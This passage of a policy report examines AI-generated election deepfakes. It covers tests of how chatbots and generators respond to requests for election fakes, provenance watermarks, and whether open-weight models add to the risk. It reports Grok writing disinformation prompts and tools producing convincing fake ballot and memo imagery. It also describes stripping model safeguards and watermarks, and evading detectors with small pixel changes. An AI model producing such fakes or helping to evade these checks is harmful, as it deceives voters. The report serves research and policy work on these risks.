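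- ChatGPT allowed about half, including JD Vance, Kamala Harris and all the New York mayoral candidates.
- Gemini, previously among the most restrictive, had begun to allow realistic images of people such as Trump and Biden.
- Sora did not show a person who had not opted in to the use of their likeness.

A picture of a politician at a protest isn't necessarily deceptive, so these results show whether the tools will depict a politician rather than whether they will help deceive people. They also show that two products from the same company could have opposite rules. OpenAI had loosened ChatGPT's image restrictions earlier in 2025 and let public figures opt out by filling in a form. It told CJR that realistic video and audio raised greater concerns about likeness and deception.

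### The 2026 midterms

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, ran its tests between February and August 2026. Its staff began with false stories that recur in US elections, such as stuffed drop boxes and noncitizen voting, and asked chatbots to draft 100 prompts for fake evidence. Lawrence Norden, a co-author of the study, described the result to Hendrix (2026) in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*. Most of the chatbots refused to write the prompts, but Grok wrote them, with a remark that its rules did not list election disinformation as a disallowed activity. In later runs, Grok wrote the prompts without that remark.

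The staff then entered the prompts into image, video and audio tools. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that every tool produced some convincing false material. The results included a person pushing a stack of mail ballots into a drop box, a raid on a voter registration drive that never happened, and a government memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. Ahmed and Norden give examples instead of success rates for each tool, so the study can't be used to rank the tools.

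Some refusals were only partial. When the testers asked Runway, a commercial generator, to show someone tampering with mail ballots, it made the scene but replaced the ballots with ordinary mail. ChatGPT's slower version would make a fake Homeland Security memo only with a label marking it as fictional, while the faster version was less strict. These responses would be hard to classify in a test that only counted refusals.

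The Brennan Center repeated its image tests in October. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, found real safety improvements at only one of the companies behind the six generators, OpenAI. ChatGPT now answered prompts about election fraud with cartoons, where in the spring it had occasionally produced realistic fakes. In April Meta AI had turned down a request for a fake executive order about voting by mail, but it now made one, with some garbled text. Gemini's pictures had become more realistic and no longer carried a visible watermark, and the remaining generators had changed little, according to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026).

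OpenAI had announced the change to ChatGPT on October 20, two days before the Brennan Center published its results, in an update to *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026). The company said it would answer requests for scenes of election interference, or for images that might discourage voting, with stylized illustrations. The change is meant to make invented scenes harder to mistake for documentary evidence while allowing commentary. OpenAI's bans on election interference still apply to these illustrations.

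A false picture of a candidate does not necessarily show election interference, however. In late October, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d'images d'OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reported that OpenAI's new image generator produced images supporting false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases. In CCDH's 2024 study, ChatGPT Plus had blocked every candidate image but made more than half of the voting scenes. By the 2026 midterms, this pattern had roughly reversed. The tests used different methods, but both found a large class of election fakes that users could get from OpenAI.

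### Policies and provenance marks in 2026

OpenAI's rules for 2026 prohibit deception and also mass-produced campaign messages for or against a candidate, including images and video, although campaigns may use the tools for work such as internal briefings and translation. An advertiser who made an attack ad with OpenAI's products would therefore have a reason not to say so, which may be part of why the tool is known for so few of the midterm ads.

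Just Security's *Tracking Tech Company Commitments to Combat the Misuse of AI in Elections* describes the 2024 Munich accord, in which technology companies committed to developing signed metadata and watermarks for realistic AI content. Since August 2, 2026, California's AI Transparency Act has required companies to attach provenance data to the images their tools generate and to offer the public free detection tools.

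OpenAI adds both the SynthID watermark and C2PA metadata, an industry-standard signed record of a file's origin, to its images, and its public checking tool looks for both. The company told NewsGuard in 2025 that it could also trace Sora videos "with high accuracy" through internal image and audio searches, which would still work after someone had stripped the marks from a file. But only OpenAI can run those searches, and it has not published an error rate for them. Google also uses SynthID, and Gemini's images kept that invisible watermark when the visible one disappeared.

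These marks help only if someone checks for them with the right tool. Norden told Hendrix that the California law doesn't require one company's detector to read another company's marks. When the Brennan Center retested chatbots after the law took effect, most of them did not look for the labels, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law*. In the earlier tests, several chatbots had failed to recognize pictures they had generated themselves. A voter who asks a chatbot whether a picture is real may therefore get a wrong answer even when the file contains a mark identifying the tool that made it.

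## What the cases show about the added effect of open weights

The added effect of open weights is the harm that would not have occurred with closed tools and older methods alone. Counting the fakes made with Stable Diffusion or Flux doesn't measure it. Open weights added nothing if someone who made a fake with a downloaded model could have got the same picture from Midjourney, but they account for all of the harm if every closed service would have refused and no older method would have worked.

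Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call this added effect marginal risk and give six steps for assessing it. An analyst identifies the threat and the people behind it, then establishes how much of the harm already happens without open models and how well existing defenses work. Next, the analyst looks for evidence that open models add to the harm, assesses how easily new defenses could offset any increase, and states the assumptions. The researchers warn against assuming that closed releases are safer, since users can get around safeguards on closed models too.

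The paper applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. The disinformation study, which covered AI-written text, showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to produce. It did not show that the propaganda works or that open models help it get past existing defenses, and it left out the cost of distribution, which is probably larger than the cost of writing. These gaps in the evidence do not establish that the marginal risk of open models is low.

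The same researchers did find a considerable marginal risk for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Users can train an open image model on photographs of a particular person and bypass safeguards that a closed provider could enforce. Non-experts can then use the trained model easily. Sergio Massa's campaign in Argentina used the same kind of training to put politicians into its pictures. But closed services have often made political fakes on request, so the marginal risk of open models is less clear for elections.

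### The argument that open weights added little

Solaiman (2024), in *Five Myths About How AI Will Affect 2024 Elections*, wrote that there was no definitive evidence that more open models notably increase election risks, and noted that the Biden robocall did not come from one. Solaiman is head of global policy at Hugging Face, which distributes downloadable models, and so has an interest in the question. Solaiman also argues that ease of access matters more than openness, because few people can use a model that needs expensive hardware. The article adds that a fake is of little use without distribution, which for the robocall required a list of voters' phone numbers.

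The traced cases fit this argument fairly well. The robocall, Imran Khan's speech and the pictures of Trump's arrest were made with closed tools. Massa's campaign, the clearest open-weight case, mostly produced material that was labeled or obviously fake. None of the known deceptive fakes has been firmly linked to a self-hosted model. But the argument holds only if the traced cases resemble the untraced ones.

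### Unequal tracing

Traced cases could understate the share of election deepfakes made with open-weight models. In an invented example, people make 100 deepfakes, 60 with closed tools and 40 with open-weight models, and investigators trace 30% of the first group and 5% of the second. The traced cases would then include 18 deepfakes made with closed tools and 2 made with open-weight models, so open-weight models would account for 10% of traced cases but 40% of all the deepfakes.

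| Invented example | Closed tools | Open-weight models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fakes made | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Traced | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Untraced | 42 | 38 | 80 |

Closed tools made 60% of these fakes but account for 90% of the traced cases (18 of 20). Looking only at the traced cases would make it seem that open-weight models hardly mattered.

The untraced cases limit how wrong that conclusion could be. If o of N cases are traced to open-weight models and u are untraced, the open-weight share is between o/N and (o + u)/N. It equals the lower limit if closed tools made every untraced fake, and the upper limit if open-weight models made them all. In the example, the limits are 2% and 82%, a range that includes the true share of 40% but also most other possible values.

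A more precise estimate requires the ratio of the two tracing rates, which nobody has measured for real election deepfakes. In the example, closed cases outnumber open ones by 9 to 1 among the traced fakes, and investigators are six times as likely to trace a closed one. Dividing 9 by 6 gives 1.5, so closed fakes outnumber open ones by 60 to 40 overall. If closed fakes were only twice as easy to trace, the same 9 to 1 would mean that closed tools made about 82% of all the fakes. If they were ten times as easy to trace, open-weight models would have made slightly more than half.

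The same limits can be calculated for the eleven best-known real cases, excluding the 2026 midterm ads, which are too numerous to treat as one case. Two involve an open-weight model family (Massa's campaign and Operation Overload's Flux images), four involve closed tools and five are untraced. The open share is therefore between 18% and 64%. Two of the attributions, Flux for Operation Overload and ElevenLabs for the Madhya Pradesh clips, each depend on a single match. Counting both cases as untraced widens the range to between 9% and 73%. For self-hosted models, the lower limit is zero because even Massa's campaign may have used a hosting company. The limits don't apply to election deepfakes in general because these eleven cases are famous ones, not a random sample.

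Self-hosted models leave no records with a provider, so closed tools are probably easier to trace. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that open-weight models are often modified and redistributed many times across several countries, which makes their use harder to track.

Some closed tools also put visible marks on their output. AFP's *Weinende Soldaten, angebliche Desertion* describes fake videos of the war in Ukraine, some of which still carried the logo of OpenAI's Sora. In others, someone seemed to have removed it. Open tools can be traced too, as when Massa's campaign showed a newspaper its methods, and a closed provider may identify a fake without saying so publicly. Overall, though, the traced cases probably exaggerate the share of closed tools by an unknown amount.

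### Whether the maker could have used something else

Even a reliable count would not establish how much open weights added, because it would not show what each maker would have done without them. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI fakes with older methods. It was written by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who helped write the marginal-risk framework, and covers every case in a WIRED database of AI use in 2024 elections around the world.

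Thirty-nine of the 78 cases showed no intent to deceive. The most common harmless use was campaigning. In 19 of the 22 campaigning cases, candidates or supporters apparently wanted to improve their material rather than mislead voters. For example, one California candidate with laryngitis openly used a voice clone to talk to voters.

For the other 39 cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that hiring video editors, Photoshop experts or voice actors to make similar content without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars each time. For example, a voice impersonator could have recorded the Biden robocall. They also cite a count by the News Literacy Project, a US education nonprofit, in which fakes made without AI appeared seven times as often as AI-generated ones in misinformation about the 2024 US election.

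If a deepfake's maker could easily have done without AI, they did not need open weights either, so the study is evidence that open weights added little. But it did not compare open models with closed ones, and its cost figures are the authors' estimates. The authors had also predicted that AI would not cause a flood of misinformation. They acknowledge that the database may have missed many cases and that the German Marshall Fund's list was longer. Some of the 78 cases, such as chatbots giving wrong answers about voting, are not deepfakes.

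Even a low price per item adds up when someone wants hundreds of items. Researchers counted 587 items from Operation Overload over about eight months, which at $300 each would have cost roughly $176,000. A well-funded campaign could pay that, but most individuals could not. A campaign that reacts to the day's news also may not have time to hire an actor.

The study's age is a bigger problem. All its cases date from 2024, before Sora 2 and the video models of 2026. Without AI, it is fairly easy to produce an equivalent still picture or short audio clip, but much harder to produce a convincing video of a politician speaking to a crowd. The conclusion may still hold, since misleading edits of real footage still cost little to make, but somebody would have to repeat the analysis with recent cases to find out.

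Whether a closed tool could have replaced an open one depends on the request and the date, as the changes in ChatGPT's filters between 2024 and 2026 show. A patient user could usually find a closed service that would make a given type of fake. Massa's campaign was probably an exception, because it needed a system trained on particular politicians. Open weights probably added something there, but most of what the campaign made was harmless, and a graphic artist could have made the posters by hand.

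The added effect of open weights includes fakes made on websites built on open-weight models, as well as those made on people's own computers. Without open weights, for example, StarryAI's unfiltered service would have needed another model.

### What happens after a ban

A closed provider can suspend the account of someone who misuses its tool, which prevents some harm if the person then gives up. Open weights reduce this benefit if the person switches to a self-hosted model instead. Two Russian influence operations provide some evidence about this effect, though neither is a clean test.

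OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a network that posed as news outlets in Africa and Britain. When OpenAI first exposed the network in October 2024, it was generating an unusually large number of AI images. A year later OpenAI found the operators using its models again and banned more accounts, but by then the operators rarely generated images. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, also concluded that after reports by Meta and OpenAI "the use of AI-generated images has fallen drastically."

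The operators kept making synthetic media, however. They used ChatGPT to write a video script in Russian, split it into two-sentence pieces and asked for a video prompt for each piece, apparently to enter into another company's model. Their YouTube and TikTok channels also featured an AI-generated newsreader. OpenAI could not confirm which service made the videos. It may have been another closed tool, so the shift from images to video is not evidence that the operators moved to open weights. The case does show that even a provider with complete records of how its own tools were used can see only that part of an operation.

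CopyCop, another Russian network, probably ran uncensored versions of Llama 3, Meta's open-weight language model, on its own servers to write articles, according to *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) by the cybersecurity company Recorded Future. The report attributes more than 300 fake websites set up that year to the network and says that John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely operates them with support from Russian military intelligence.

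The company reached this conclusion from several clues:

- An article from February 2025 contained leftover text from a chatbot, which gave the end of its training data as January 2023. That is close to the March 2023 date for the Llama model that Recorded Future considered the best match, and models often get this date slightly wrong.
- At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, Dougan complained about the Western bias of existing models and mentioned an uncensored version of Llama.
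- A script that Dougan showed on French television called Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own machine.
- A web address linked to Dougan had hosted a login page for Open WebUI, software that people often use to chat with self-hosted models.

The Washington Post and the US Treasury had already reported that Russian military intelligence helped pay for the servers. The combined evidence of self-hosting is good, but the evidence for the exact models is weaker. Recorded Future named two candidates, dolphin-2.9-llama3-8b and Llama-3-8B-Lexi-Uncensored, because they were the most popular uncensored versions of the model it had in mind. It describes both as likely in use in its summary, but says only that CopyCop is potentially using one of them in its detailed discussion.

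CopyCop used these models to write articles, which mostly served to make its fake news sites look real. Of 35 new sites aimed at American readers, 29 had only republished rewritten news. CopyCop also spread deepfakes, including a video in which a supposed 16-year-old falsely accused Armenia's prime minister of sexual abuse, but Recorded Future did not identify the tools used to make them. The network's original stories and videos reached their audience through pro-Russian influencers, which supports Solaiman's point about distribution.

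No provider's ban is known to have pushed CopyCop toward self-hosting. Dougan's complaints suggest that the network wanted a model that would write from a Russian perspective. Even so, Meta has no way to suspend a copy of Llama on a server in Russia, whereas OpenAI could disrupt at least one part of the Stop News operation. However, Recorded Future thinks that removing a model's safeguards can make it worse at following instructions, and that this probably contributed to the leftover chatbot text that helped expose CopyCop.

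### The case against open weights

CopyCop is an example of what opponents of open weights fear, although it involved text. In *How to Regulate Unsecured “Open-Source” AI*, Harris (2023), a former Meta employee who teaches at Berkeley, calls open-weight models "the best choice for bad actors" in almost all cases. Harris points out that users can remove the models' safeguards, and that nobody can monitor the models, recall them or limit how much they produce on a user's own machine. These points are true of self-hosted models regardless of past cases. However, Harris's main election example is the Slovak recording, one of the untraced cases.

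Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) similarly expect attackers to prefer open models, so they used only those to generate the 10,800 clips of invented politicians in *CivicBench*, a test for video detectors. They write that commercial services mark their videos and block many requests for real politicians, while open models run on one consumer graphics card and carry no mark that a detector could rely on. They note that a user can remove one open image generator's watermark by editing one line of code. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) also warns that open release undermines reliable provenance marks.

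Cakiroglu and colleagues also found that detection, the alternative to marks, is weak. The best published detector they tested had an AUC of 78%, where guessing would score 50%. Changing each pixel by at most one of 256 brightness levels hid nearly every fake from the detectors that were not built to resist such attacks. The team's own detector had an AUC of 94% and still caught about two-thirds of the fakes after changes twice as large. An attacker can alter video from a closed tool in the same way, but the tool's provider may still have a record of generating it.

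This reasonably explains why a careful attacker would choose a self-hosted model, but it is a prediction about what attackers would do. The traced cases don't confirm or refute it, because a careful attacker's fakes are the least likely to be traced. Many people who made election deepfakes were not careful. Some used their own accounts and others openly said they had used AI, so the lack of records would not have helped them.

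### Open voice and video models in 2026

Makers may also have chosen closed tools in 2023 and 2024 for their quality. The testing company Artificial Analysis asks people to compare two outputs without knowing which model made them, then turns the votes into Elo ratings, as in chess. A lead of 100 points means people prefer the higher-rated model about 64% of the time.

In Artificial Analysis' *Speech Arena Leaderboard* of August 2026, XTTS-v2, a downloadable voice model released in November 2023, had a rating of 914. ElevenLabs' Multilingual v2, released three months earlier, had 1,097, so someone who wanted a natural voice at the time of the Biden robocall had a good reason to pay ElevenLabs. The best open model of 2026, Fish Audio S2 Pro, had 1,123, slightly above Multilingual v2 but 106 points below the closed leader, which listeners would prefer about 65% of the time. The ranking compares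 each company's stock voices, so it doesn't measure how well a model clones a particular politician.

Open video models caught up faster. In Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* from June 2026, the best open model had a rating of 976 and the two closed leaders had 1,211. MiniMax H3, an open-weight model released in July, had a rating of 1,184 by late August in Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, against 1,191 for the closed leader, a difference within the margin of error. The best open model from March had 955 on the same list. That ranking covers models that animate a still image, which is one way to make a photograph of a politician move and speak. A second strong open model, Pika H3 Flex, came out in October and was 35 points behind MiniMax H3 in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)* in late November.

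The ratings measure general preferences, not success at deceiving voters, and they don't show what hardware each model needs. If the best open video models need expensive machines, Solaiman's point about access still applies, though more to individuals than to governments and well-funded campaigns. But someone who wants a convincing fake video no longer has to accept much worse quality to avoid a closed provider's filters and records. The preference for closed tools in the traced cases from 2023 and 2024 may partly reflect a quality gap that has since nearly disappeared for video and narrowed for voices, so those cases are a poor guide to which tools deepfake makers will choose now.
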